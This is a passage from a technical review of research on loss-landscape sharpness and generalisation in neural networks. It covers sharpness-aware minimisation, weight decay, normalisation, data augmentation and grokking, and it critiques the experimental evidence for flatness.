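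At a minimum of the loss, the ideal objective is about L + ρ²λ_max/2. Elsewhere the gradient g also contributes, and the quadratic approximation gives the upper bound L + ρ‖g‖ + ρ²λ_max/2, which the objective reaches if the gradient points along the top eigenvector. The gradient term is larger than the curvature term when ‖g‖ exceeds ρλ_max/2. This threshold is 0.6 for λ_max = 24 and ρ = 0.05, the default that Foret and colleagues recommend. SAM also chooses its uphill direction from the gradient alone, so Kaur and colleagues describe the practical algorithm as penalising a proxy for ρ‖g‖.

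The uphill step depends on w, so the exact gradient of the loss at the uphill point has an extra term. Foret and colleagues drop this term as another shortcut to save time. To their surprise, including it in an initial experiment made performance worse.

### Accuracy gains

In 2020, SAM set several records in image classification. Because SAM needs extra computation, Foret and colleagues trained the networks without it for both the same number of epochs and twice as many, and reported the better result. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, SAM cut the test error from 18.8% to 16.5%. For a PyramidNet that already used heavy regularisation and augmentation, it cut the error only from 10.6% to 10.3%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 trained for 400 epochs had an error of 18.4% with SAM and 20.9% without it. The best result without SAM was 20.3%, after 200 epochs.

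SAM still does better in more recent comparisons, by margins that depend on the task. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained three image classifiers from scratch and gave SGD twice as many epochs as SAM. SAM beat SGD by 2.2 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-100, 0.6 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, and 0.2 to 0.3 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. When they fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, SAM gained 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

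### Lower λ_max without higher accuracy

In small-batch training, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) gives a lower λ_max and higher accuracy than SGD. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and found a final λ_max of about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM. They left out batch normalisation because it makes the Hessian harder to interpret.

Kaur and colleagues tested whether a lower λ_max always comes with higher test accuracy. They varied ρ in the VGG-11 set-up from their learning-rate experiments, without batch normalisation. They used small and large batches and learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05, and averaged over four runs. As ρ grew, λ_max fell at both batch sizes, but test accuracy rose only with small batches and fell slightly with large ones. A Fixup ResNet-32, which also has no normalisation layers, behaved the same way at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.15.

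VGG-11 with batch normalisation was an exception, since its accuracy rose with ρ at both batch sizes. Although each setting was run only once, this result limits the counterexample to networks without normalisation, as did the result when Kaur and colleagues raised the learning rate.

Batch size affects SAM in a way that it doesn't affect SGD, because every example in a batch shares one uphill step. Foret and colleagues noticed this when they split batches across several processors, each of which computed its own uphill step from m examples. Smaller m tended to give lower test error for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. They also measured sharpness as the average rise in loss when each group of m examples has its own worst-case step. On two public collections of trained networks, this measure was more informative about the generalisation gap when m was smaller. Sharpness of the full training loss,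 the version closest to λ_max, was less informative.

### What SAM minimises

In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) offer a theoretical answer to why the batch size matters. They assume that the minima of the training loss form a connected surface, as in overparameterised networks, and analyse which way SAM drifts along it.

A loss with two weights shows the drift:

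L = ½yx².

Every point with x = 0 and y > 0 is a minimum, and λ_max there is y. Gradient descent that starts close to this line converges to it with y almost unchanged. SAM keeps moving along the line because it computes the gradient after an uphill step, which puts x about ρ away from the line. The slope in the y direction at that point is about ρ²/2, so each update lowers y by about ηρ²/2. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, starting from y = 1, y falls by about 0.00014 per step and takes roughly 700 steps to reach 0.9.

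With many weights, the same thing happens if the uphill step points along the top eigenvector. Wen, Ma and Li prove that full-batch SAM reaches this alignment on its own. Near a minimum, SAM makes the weights jump back and forth across the valley, and the jumps gradually line up with the top eigenvector. SAM then moves along the surface of minima in the direction that lowers λ_max fastest.

With one example per batch, SAM lowers the Hessian trace instead. At an interpolating solution of a network with one output, the Hessian of the loss on a single example has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its largest eigenvalue equals its trace. SAM lowers this eigenvalue for each example in turn, and the average of these eigenvalues over the examples is the trace of the full Hessian. In the earlier case of two training examples with curvature 200 along different weights, the full Hessian has a λ_max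 of 100 and a trace of 200, and single-example SAM reduces the trace.

The table lists what each procedure favours among solutions with equal training loss, when ρ is small.

| Procedure | Quantity it makes small |
|---|---|
| Minimise the exact worst loss within ρ | λ_max |
| Minimise the loss after one uphill gradient step, exactly | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Minimise the average loss over random steps of length ρ | Hessian trace |
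| SAM with the full batch | λ_max |
| SAM with one example per batch | Hessian trace |

The odd-looking result in the second row arises because an exact optimiser can approach the surface of minima from the gentlest direction, where the uphill step raises the loss least. That increase doesn't measure curvature in the steep directions. SAM avoids the problem only because it omits the extra gradient term. Each of its two approximations is misleading on its own, but together they recover the intended effect, at least with the full batch.

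This may explain the results of Kaur and colleagues. If average curvature matters for generalisation and worst-case curvature does not, SAM should help with small batches and do little with large ones, even though λ_max falls in both cases. Wen, Ma and Li also point out that Foret and colleagues' guarantee for SAM rests on average sharpness, and that worst-case sharpness is only a looser upper bound. But Kaur and colleagues did not measure the Hessian trace, so this explanation is untested on their networks.

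The theorems' assumptions also differ from common practice. They require ρ to be much smaller than η, whereas a common setting is ρ = 0.05 with η = 0.1. The drift takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, which is 4,000 at those values, and the analysis leaves out momentum, weight decay and normalisation. The alignment can fail for batch sizes between one and the whole training set, which nearly all training uses. If the losses on two batches have different top eigenvectors, no single point aligns each batch's gradient with its own top eigenvector. What SAM minimises at these batch sizes is an open question.

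### Aiming at the top eigenvector

Luo and colleagues set out to make SAM act on λ_max in ordinary small-batch training. They model SAM by a stochastic differential equation, whose drift follows the gradient of approximately

L + ρ·(average of ‖g_B‖) + ½ρ²·(average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B/‖g_B‖²),

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian on a batch. The last average is nearly the same as the batch sharpness of Andreyev and Beneventano. It becomes the average λ_max of the batch losses only if each batch gradient points along the top eigenvector of its own Hessian. In a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues found this alignment to be poor throughout training, and SAM did not reduce λ_max efficiently.

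They also ran two versions of SAM that separate the terms in this formula. The first, Reverse-SAM, takes the same step of length ρ *downhill* before computing the gradient. The curvature term ½δᵀHδ is the same for δ and −δ, so if SAM worked by penalising curvature near a minimum, reversing the step should make no difference. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 95.5% accuracy with SAM but 94.4% with Reverse-SAM, below the 94.8% they report for SGD. The second version, which adds ρ times the gradient length to the loss as an explicit penalty, reached 95.0%. Neither term alone seems to account for SAM's advantage.

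The paper's own method, Eigen-SAM, adds a component along the top eigenvector to the uphill step. It estimates this eigenvector every 100 training steps with five rounds of power iteration. The algorithm removes the part of the eigenvector that points along the gradient, multiplies the rest by α = 0.2, adds it to the normalised gradient, and scales the sum by ρ. The table gives test accuracies over three runs, most with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

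| Network | Dataset | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.6% | 77.4% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
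| Vision transformer, pretrained | CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 89.5% | 89.8% |

Eigen-SAM does best in every row. For the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, its gain over SGD is about a third larger than SAM's. Estimating the eigenvector only once every 1,000 steps keeps most of the benefit and adds less than 1% to the training time.

Eigen-SAM intervenes on λ_max more directly than any other experiment on SAM, but the change it makes is small. If the gradient starts out perpendicular to the top eigenvector, adding 0.2 of that eigenvector turns the step by about 11 degrees, and only about 4% of the step's squared length then lies along the eigenvector. Eigen-SAM also didn't isolate λ_max, because in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 it gave a lower Hessian trace and more eigenvalues close to zero than SAM did, as well as a lower λ_max.

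The plain SAM baselines may also be weak. Foret and colleagues had trained the same WideResNet for 200 epochs with the same basic augmentation, and plain SAM reached 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 97.3% on CIFAR-10, both higher than the Eigen-SAM results in the table. Luo and colleagues took their values of ρ from Foret and colleagues and did not retune them for their own recipe. The improvement from Eigen-SAM is therefore smaller than the difference between the two recipes for plain SAM, and it may shrink under a better recipe.

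### Gains before the loss converges

SAM helps most when some of the training labels are wrong. Foret and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and tested on clean images. A ResNet-32 reached 68.8% accuracy with SGD and 93.4% with SAM. With 80% random labels, the accuracies were 26.2% and 77.9%.

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that flatness at the end of training cannot explain SAM's advantage when some training labels are wrong. In this setting, test accuracy peaks partway through training, long before the loss converges, and then drops as the network memorises the wrong labels. SAM's advantage is a higher peak, which occurs when the weights are nowhere near a minimum.

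Baek and colleagues looked for the cause in individual gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on one example is a product of two factors. One is the error in the predicted probabilities, and the other is the network's Jacobian, which describes how the outputs change with the weights. In a linear classifier, the Jacobian doesn't depend on the weights, so SAM can only change the error factor. If SAM takes a separate uphill step for each example, it multiplies that example's gradient by

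(1 + e^z)/(1 + e^(z−C)),

where z is the output in favour of the given label and C is ρ times the length of the input. With C = 1, an example that the classifier fits well, with z = 3, gets a gradient 2.5 times as large. For a badly fitted one with z = −3, the factor is 1.03. Correctly labelled examples are usually the first that a classifier fits, so SAM keeps them influential for longer, and the classifier learns more of them before it starts on the wrong labels.

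Neural networks show this reweighting too, but it explained little of their gain from SAM. Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, applying SAM's uphill step to only one of the two factors at a time. The figures are the best test accuracies reached during training.

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM on the error factor only | 54.1% |
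| SAM on the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| SAM on both | 69.5% |
| SGD with penalties on the last layer | 60.8% |

They explain why the Jacobian matters using a two-layer linear network, where perturbing the Jacobian amounts to penalising the size of the hidden activations and of the last layer's weights. This keeps the outputs small, so examples that the network already classifies correctly retain some loss and keep contributing to the gradient. The last row of the table shows that applying these penalties directly, without any uphill step, recovers about half of SAM's advantage.

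This explanation accounts for the results with noisy labels much better than those with clean ones. In their experiments without label noise, which also used no data augmentation, SAM beat SGD by 8 points, while the last-layer penalties gained only 1 point. The explanation also depends on when the gains occur, and a defender of flatness could argue that curvature matters along the whole path of training. That differs from the usual claim, which is about curvature at the solution where training ends.

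### Learning the harder feature

Another proposal concerns which features a network learns. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, used datasets in which two features both predict the label, such as hair colour and gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. SGD tends to learn the easier feature well and neglect the other.

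To measure how well a network had learned each feature, they froze its internal layers and trained a new linear output layer to recognise that feature on a small, balanced dataset where the two features were unrelated. On CelebA, the error for the harder feature was 20.9% after SGD and 15.1% after SAM, and for the easier feature 10.9% and 8.7%. The ordinary test error differed much less, at 4.7% and 4.3%. On a dataset that combines handwritten digits with CIFAR images, both methods had almost no test error, but the error for the CIFAR feature was 12.7% with SGD and 10.2% with SAM.

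In a small artificial problem, Springer and colleagues traced the difference to two effects of SAM's update. The update spreads influence more evenly across the training examples, much as in the linear classifiers of Baek and colleagues, and it slows the learning of features that the network already represents well. They offer this to explain why SAM helps when the data change after training, and to complement explanations of its ordinary test accuracy. But better features could also produce some of the gain in ordinary test accuracy, and neither effect is described in terms of the curvature of the loss.

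### A regulariser is not an explanation

Controlled experiments that replace SGD with SAM show that SAM improves accuracy in many settings, but they don't show why. SAM lowers λ_max and the Hessian trace, penalises large gradients, shrinks the last layer's activations and weights, and changes how much each example influences training. Any of these effects could cause the improvement, and the cause may differ between clean and noisy labels.

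Cheng and colleagues distinguish between a good training penalty and a good explanatory measure, but the success of SAM tends to blur this distinction. They expect that a quantity that reliably orders networks by their generalisation will usually make a promising penalty, but that a quantity can work as a penalty without ordering networks reliably. Their list of common regularisers includes SAM for sharpness and weight decay for complexity, and a good result with either does not show that the corresponding quantity orders networks reliably.

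The failures of SAM are more informative about λ_max than its successes. SAM lowered λ_max in the large-batch networks of Kaur and colleagues but did not improve their generalisation, which suggests that a lower λ_max is not enough. Some unrelated harm from large-batch SAM could have cancelled the benefit, but raising the learning rate with large batches also lowered λ_max without improving generalisation. In some constructed problems, the flattest solution also generalises badly.

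Eigen-SAM is the best evidence that reducing λ_max itself improves generalisation, though a further control would strengthen it. Luo and colleagues compared it with SAM and SGD, but not with a version that adds an equally large component along another high-curvature direction, such as the second or tenth Hessian eigenvector. If those versions improved accuracy just as much, the benefit would come from curvature in general or from the altered step, not from λ_max.

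## Dropout, batch normalisation, weight decay and data augmentation

Unlike SAM, most methods for improving test accuracy are not designed to find flat solutions, so they show how λ_max behaves when nobody is trying to lower it. In experiments with these methods, accuracy has improved while λ_max stayed the same or rose, and worsened while λ_max fell.

### Dropout beyond the useful range

Kaur and colleagues applied dropout to both hidden layers of a fully connected network and varied the dropout rate, the probability of switching off a unit at each training step. They trained on Fashion-MNIST to 99% training accuracy, with several learning rates and with small and large batches, and averaged three runs per setting. They turned dropout off when computing λ_max, because networks normally make predictions without it.

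λ_max generally fell as the dropout rate rose, at both batch sizes. Test accuracy improved slightly up to a rate of about 0.2 and got worse at very high rates. With batches of 100 and η = 0.1, the network trained with a rate of 0.7 had a lower λ_max than the one trained with 0.1, and lower test accuracy. An engineer who chose the dropout rate by looking for the lowest λ_max would have picked one that was much too high.

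A dropout rate of 0.7 leaves only about 30% of the units active at each step, and the harm from this may outweigh the benefit of the flatter solution. λ_max does not show the dropout rate at which the harm begins.

### Batch normalisation at equal λ_max

Kaur and colleagues also trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, using a range of learning rates and running each setting four times. At most learning rates, the two versions had nearly the same λ_max, as the 2/η limit predicts for large batches.

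Networks with batch normalisation were less accurate than plain ones at low learning rates and more accurate at high learning rates. Where λ_max differed between the two, a lower value did not always go with higher accuracy. With small batches and low learning rates, the normalised networks had both lower λ_max and lower accuracy.

Measuring λ_max in a normalised network takes care because the result can depend on the point chosen. Cohen and colleagues trained such networks with very small learning rates η and sometimes found that λ_max levelled off below 2/η when measured at the weights after each step. When measured between successive steps, it levelled off just above 2/η, as expected.

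A loss with a single weight shows how this can happen. Let L = 50 ln(1 + x²), which has a curvature of 100 at its minimum, x = 0, and less on either side. With η = 0.025, the limit is 80, so gradient descent can't settle at the minimum. It ends up jumping between x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, because the slope at 0.5 is 40 and the step therefore has length 1. The curvature is only 48 at both landing points, but it averages 80 along the step. The size of the next step depends on how much the slope changes over the whole jump, so stability depends on this average.

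Kaur and colleagues trained each normalised network for one extra step, computed λ_max at eight evenly spaced points between the last two sets of weights, and took the highest value. If they had measured λ_max only at the final weights, normalisation might have seemed to flatten the solution at low learning rates.

### Two ways for weight decay to raise λ_max

Shrinking the weights with weight decay can make the loss sharper, partly because of the cross-entropy loss and partly because of normalisation layers.

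With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the Hessian is approximately the average over training examples of

p(1 − p) · JJᵀ,

where p is again the probability of the correct class and J is the gradient of the network's output score with respect to the weights. Cohen and colleagues found that this approximation gives λ_max very accurately. The matrix JJᵀ describes how sensitive the output is to the weights, and p(1 − p) is the factor that shrinks with confidence. If the score in favour of the correct class, the logit margin, is 2, then p is 0.88 and p(1 − p) is about 0.105. At a margin of 6, p is 0.9975 and p(1 − p) is about 0.0025. The classification is the same, but the curvature is 43 times lower.

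In a network trained to tell aeroplanes from cars, the largest eigenvalue of the average JJᵀ grew until the end of training, but λ_max fell in the final phase because the growing margins made p(1 − p) shrink faster than that eigenvalue grew. Gradient descent can raise all the margins by scaling up the last layer.

Weight decay limits this growth. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and one training example with input 1, so that the margin is w, and a penalty of γw²/2 is added to the loss. Training stops where 1 − p = γw, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. This happens near w = 6 with γ = 0.0004, and near w = 2 with γ = 0.06. Both classifiers give every input the same label, but the one with the stronger penalty is less confident and its training loss is 43 times as curved.

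*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) analyses a separate effect of normalisation layers. If a normalisation layer follows a layer of weights, multiplying all those weights by a positive constant c does not change the network's output, because the normalisation divides c out. When this holds for all the weights, L(cw) = L(w), and differentiating twice shows that the Hessian at cw is the Hessian at w divided by c². Halving the weights therefore quadruples λ_max without changing any prediction. Unlike the rescaling of ReLU networks, this requires no compensating change in another layer.

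Weight decay shrinks the weights this way automatically. With η = 0.1 and a typical weight decay of 0.0005, it shortens them by 0.005% per step. Once the gradient is close to zero, λ_max doubles about every 6,900 steps until it reaches the 2/η limit.

### Weight decay in practice

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, predicted that weight decay raises λ_max and tested this on five kinds of network. The argument extends the confidence effect to deeper networks, where larger weights also make the output more sensitive. Suppose a network multiplies its input, 1, by three equal weights to give a score z, and its loss is e^(−z), which cross-entropy approaches when the loss is low. At z = 2, λ_max is 0.68, and at z = 6 it is 0.072. The larger weights alone would have raised the curvature about sixfold, but e^(−z) falls 55-fold. At z = 1, λ_max is only 0.37, so the prediction holds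 only for examples that the network already fits well. (Granziol's formula for this network leaves out a term, which changes the values but not the direction.)

The table compares networks trained without weight decay and with it. The accuracies are for images held out from training.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Effect of weight decay on λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 93.5% | 94.1% | 12.3 to 15.8 |
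| Fully connected, one hidden layer | MNIST | 94.4% | 96.7% | higher |
| PreResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 77.4% | higher |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | more than 5 points lower | | almost 30 times higher |

The fifth network, a nine-layer convolutional one, also had a higher λ_max with weight decay, and its generalisation gap in loss fell from 1.89 to 1.57.

Logistic regression is the simplest case because it has no hidden layers, no normalisation and no separate valleys in its loss. Granziol tried two strengths of weight decay, and λ_max and accuracy rose together. But accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, or 30 of 5,000 images, and the two strengths differ by only four images. The gains for the deeper networks are much larger.

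Batch normalisation uses each batch's mean and standard deviation during training, and fixed values during prediction. For the WideResNet, λ_max was almost 30 times higher with weight decay in training mode and nearly 1,000 times higher in prediction mode, so the size of the effect depends heavily on a choice that many studies don't report. Granziol also gives Frobenius norms, which differ by a factor of five million in prediction mode. A Frobenius norm could grow that much more than λ_max only if most of the network's 36.5 million eigenvalues were about as large as the top one, but nearly all of them are close to zero. The figures look more like averages of squared eigenvalues, so the λ_max ratios are safer to use.

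These networks were trained for a fixed number of epochs, not to a fixed loss. The PreResNet reached 99.89% training accuracy with weight decay and 99.99% without, so the sharper network was probably also less confident. At equal training loss, the difference in λ_max might shrink or disappear. Even so, choosing the finished network with the lower λ_max would have meant choosing the worse one each time, and Yoshida and Miyato had already observed regularised networks with a higher λ_max and higher accuracy.

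Granziol found a similar reversal between optimisers. Gadam combines Adam with weight decay and averages the weights late in training. On CIFAR-100, it gave a VGG-16 higher accuracy than SGD and a λ_max almost 40 times as high (the abstract says 30). But the two runs used very different learning rates and weight decay. Because this VGG-16 has batch normalisation, a smaller weight norm would by itself raise λ_max, and Gadam may have produced one.

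### Removing the effect of weight length

Lyu and colleagues correct for the length of the weights by measuring λ_max after scaling the weights to length one. They call this spherical sharpness, and it equals the original λ_max times the squared length of the original weights.

The correction matters most at the edge of stability. In full-batch training with weight decay, the weights shrink until λ_max reaches 2/η, then oscillate across the valley. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, this oscillation slowly moves the network towards solutions with lower spherical sharpness. λ_max doesn't reflect this change because it stays near 2/η. With η = 0.1, it is about 20 whether the spherical sharpness is 2,000 and the squared length of the weights is 100, or they have fallen to 500 and 25.

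A normalised VGG-11 trained this way on CIFAR-10 fitted all its training images after about 680 steps, at 69.1% test accuracy. Over the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. Training then became unstable for a while, and test accuracy climbed to 84.3%. In a second experiment, a model was trained to fill in a 50 × 50 table of numbers from 32% of its entries. Its spherical sharpness fell steeply during training, and its test loss fell from 1.12 to 0.013.

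These results count against λ_max and in favour of a corrected version of flatness, but they are correlations within single runs. Removing batch normalisation or weight decay eliminated both the fall in spherical sharpness and the gain in accuracy, so neither experiment shows whether one can occur without the other. For linear regression with batch normalisation, Lyu and colleagues prove that the process ends at the linear model with the smallest weights. In that setting, low spherical sharpness is equivalent to small weights, so either could explain good test performance.

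### Replacing SGD with Adam

A correlation between flatness and generalisation that holds within a sweep under one optimiser can disappear under another. To test this, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, trained networks that all fit their training data but differed widely in test performance. They produced these differences by adding wrongly labelled images to the training set, because a network that memorises more wrong labels does worse on new images. One network, with two hidden layers of 40 units, learned to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 500 correctly labelled examples. Another, a ResNet-50, learned to tell cars from cats.

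The experiments mostly used a version of Keskar and colleagues' box measure, taken when training error first reached zero. For the digit network, they also used the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the product of the 50 largest. With plain SGD, networks that were flatter by any of the three measures tended to generalise better, though with a lot of scatter. With Adam, the correlation broke down for all three, although test accuracy was about as good as with SGD.

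The box measure also failed with momentum, with the optimisers Adagrad and RMSProp, and with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly seeks flat regions. The failure with momentum matters especially because most image classifiers train with it. The measure worked about as well for full-batch gradient descent as for SGD. On the ResNet-50, switching to Adam weakened the correlation less, but Adam couldn't fit the larger numbers of wrong labels there, so the comparison covers a narrower range of networks.

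As a replacement, Zhang and colleagues estimate the probability that a network with random weights would give all the training and test images the same labels as the trained network does. The logarithm of this probability tracked test error under every optimiser they tried. Computing it requires the test images, though not their labels.

They also followed one network for 1,000 epochs after it had fitted its training set. Its sharpness kept falling, as expected from the p(1 − p) factor, although its predicted labels no longer changed. When they rescaled its layers partway through, as Dinh and colleagues did, sharpness jumped and then quickly dropped back with further training. This supports the reply that ordinary training doesn't end at the extreme weights this rescaling produces.

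### Augmentation and the complexity of the function

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared weight decay, data augmentation (random rotations and crops) and SAM, alone or in combination, under tighter controls. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each of ten random seeds, every method started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order.

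They left λ_max out because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the network's function. Instead they used Petzka and colleagues' relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which measures how strongly the loss responds to scaling all the weights together. A third measure, the average change in loss at 100 random points near the solution, mostly agreed with these two. Higher values mean a sharper solution on all three measures, including relative flatness. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration error (the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right) and accuracy on images with noise, compression and other common distortions. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

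| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on distorted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
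| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

In almost every column, the flattest network performs worst and the sharpest performs best. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 but weaker on TinyImageNet, where SAM alone gave a slightly lower Fisher–Rao norm than the baseline and higher accuracy. The pattern also did not hold when Mason-Williams and colleagues varied SAM's radius on CIFAR-10. The largest radius, 0.5, gave the highest Fisher–Rao norm and only 62.9% accuracy, while the smallest, 0.0025, gave a flatter and slightly better network than the baseline.

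Confidence may explain much of this. Both measures are unaffected by rescaling, but they still depend on p(1 − p). In the one-weight classifier, relative flatness equals w²p(1 − p), which is 0.42 at a margin of 2 and 0.0085 at 9.2, where p is 0.9999. The baseline ResNet fitted every training image with an average loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a p of roughly 0.9999. Training accuracy (test accuracy plus the gap) was about 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM, so those networks had fitted their data less completely. On CIFAR-100, weight decay alone cut calibration error from 0.220 to 0.099 and tripled the Fisher–Rao norm, while accuracy slipped from 53.0% to 52.1%. These results are consistent with weight decay mainly making the network less confident.

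The training recipe is also weak. Its baseline reaches 72% on CIFAR-10, far below the 94.8% that Luo and colleagues got from the same architecture with SGD, and the ranking might differ in better-trained networks.

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose another explanation, that sharpness reflects how complex a network's learned function is, such as how tightly its decision boundary has to fit between the classes. In one test, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. As the rings moved closer together, the networks became sharper on both measures, though all still classified every test point correctly. This shows that sharpness can rise without memorisation or a loss of accuracy. But all the networks trained for 300 epochs, and those with less room between the rings may also have ended up less confident.

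In a second test, they replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. All the ResNets fitted their labels perfectly and reached a similar training loss. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, but they computed it on the original labels, and most of these networks are far from a minimum of the loss on those labels. Relative flatness doesn't depend on the labels, and it rose only from 34 to 47. The SAM network in the table had a relative flatness of 75, so by this measure it would have learned a more complex function than a network that had memorised 50,000 random labels.

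Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of complexity, and that the causal relationship between the training method, the learned function and sharpness is unresolved. Their explanation is hard to test without a separate measure of complexity, because any network that turns out sharper than expected could be called more complex.

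## Delayed generalisation in small transformers

Most networks start to generalise while they are still fitting the training set, so it is hard to tell which changes in λ_max accompany fitting and which accompany generalisation. Grokking separates the two in time, because the network fits its training set first and generalises only much later, often after tens or hundreds of thousands of further steps.

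The usual task is modular addition. The network receives two integers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, the answer for 5 and 110 is 2, and there are 12,769 ordered pairs. A network can fit a training subset of these pairs by memorising them in a lookup table, which doesn't help with the other pairs, or by learning the rule, which works for all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that both solutions can have the same training loss. It defines the grokking delay as the time to reach a chosen test accuracy divided by the time to reach the same training accuracy. A network that reaches that accuracy on the training set after 200 steps and on the test set after 6,000 has a delay of 30.

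Grokking, or delayed generalisation, occurs only under certain conditions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the pairs for training, because the delay disappears with larger shares. Most set-ups also use weight decay. When grokking occurs, researchers can compare a memorising and a generalising solution of the same network, both with almost no training error.

### Training networks to be sharper

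In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on half of all pairs for a million steps, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They tracked relative flatness, a measure from Petzka and colleagues that is higher for sharper solutions. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised the training pairs and fell sharply around the time the network started to generalise. It never fell before generalisation began, so the timing doesn't show which change caused the other, and weight decay could have caused both.

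For a causal test, they added a term to the training loss that rewards sharpness. They used four networks: a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, and two pretrained language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, on SST-5, a task with five sentiment classes. In place of relative flatness itself, they used an upper bound that takes less computation. For one example, this proxy is

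‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · (1 − p₁² − p₂² − …),

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the feature vector that enters it, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted class probabilities. The last factor is 0 when the network is certain and 0.9 when it gives ten classes equal probability. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped the length of W. The last column of the table gives the highest value the proxy can take under each cap.

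| Network | Validation accuracy, normal | Validation accuracy, sharpness rewarded | Proxy, sharpness rewarded | Highest possible proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% | over 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% | over 600 | 720 |

All four networks still fitted nearly all their training examples. When Han and colleagues removed the sharpness term partway through training, validation accuracy returned to about its normal level. On CIFAR-10, the proxy fell from 2,210 to 1.9. Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.

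The last two columns suggest a different reading, which is that the experiment changed the networks' confidence at least as much as the geometry of the loss. The proxy can come this close to its ceiling only if the probabilities are almost equal across classes. On CIFAR-10, a value of 2,210 corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the top class, with the rest split evenly among the other nine. The sharpness term uses softened probabilities, so the network's own figure may be nearer 42%. These networks classified their training images correctly, but with very little confidence. A network that training keeps from becoming confident may generalise worse for that reason alone.

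The recovery in accuracy is also hard to attribute to flatness, because when Han and colleagues removed the sharpness term on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, decayed it on a schedule and added weight decay. All of these changes can improve accuracy independently of flatness. In another of their runs, with a sharpness term a tenth as strong, the relative flatness measure stayed high, meaning the solution was still sharp, but validation accuracy ended only slightly below the normal 78%. This is evidence against flatness being necessary for generalisation.

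### Adding the same vector to every class

The proxy is also flawed because adding the same vector to every row of W can change it, although the predictions stay the same. Suppose a classifier has two classes, a single feature equal to 1, and rows 1 and −1. It gives the first class a probability of 0.88, and the proxy is 0.42. Adding 10 to both rows leaves the probability at 0.88 but raises the proxy to 42. Exact relative flatness is 0.42 in both cases.

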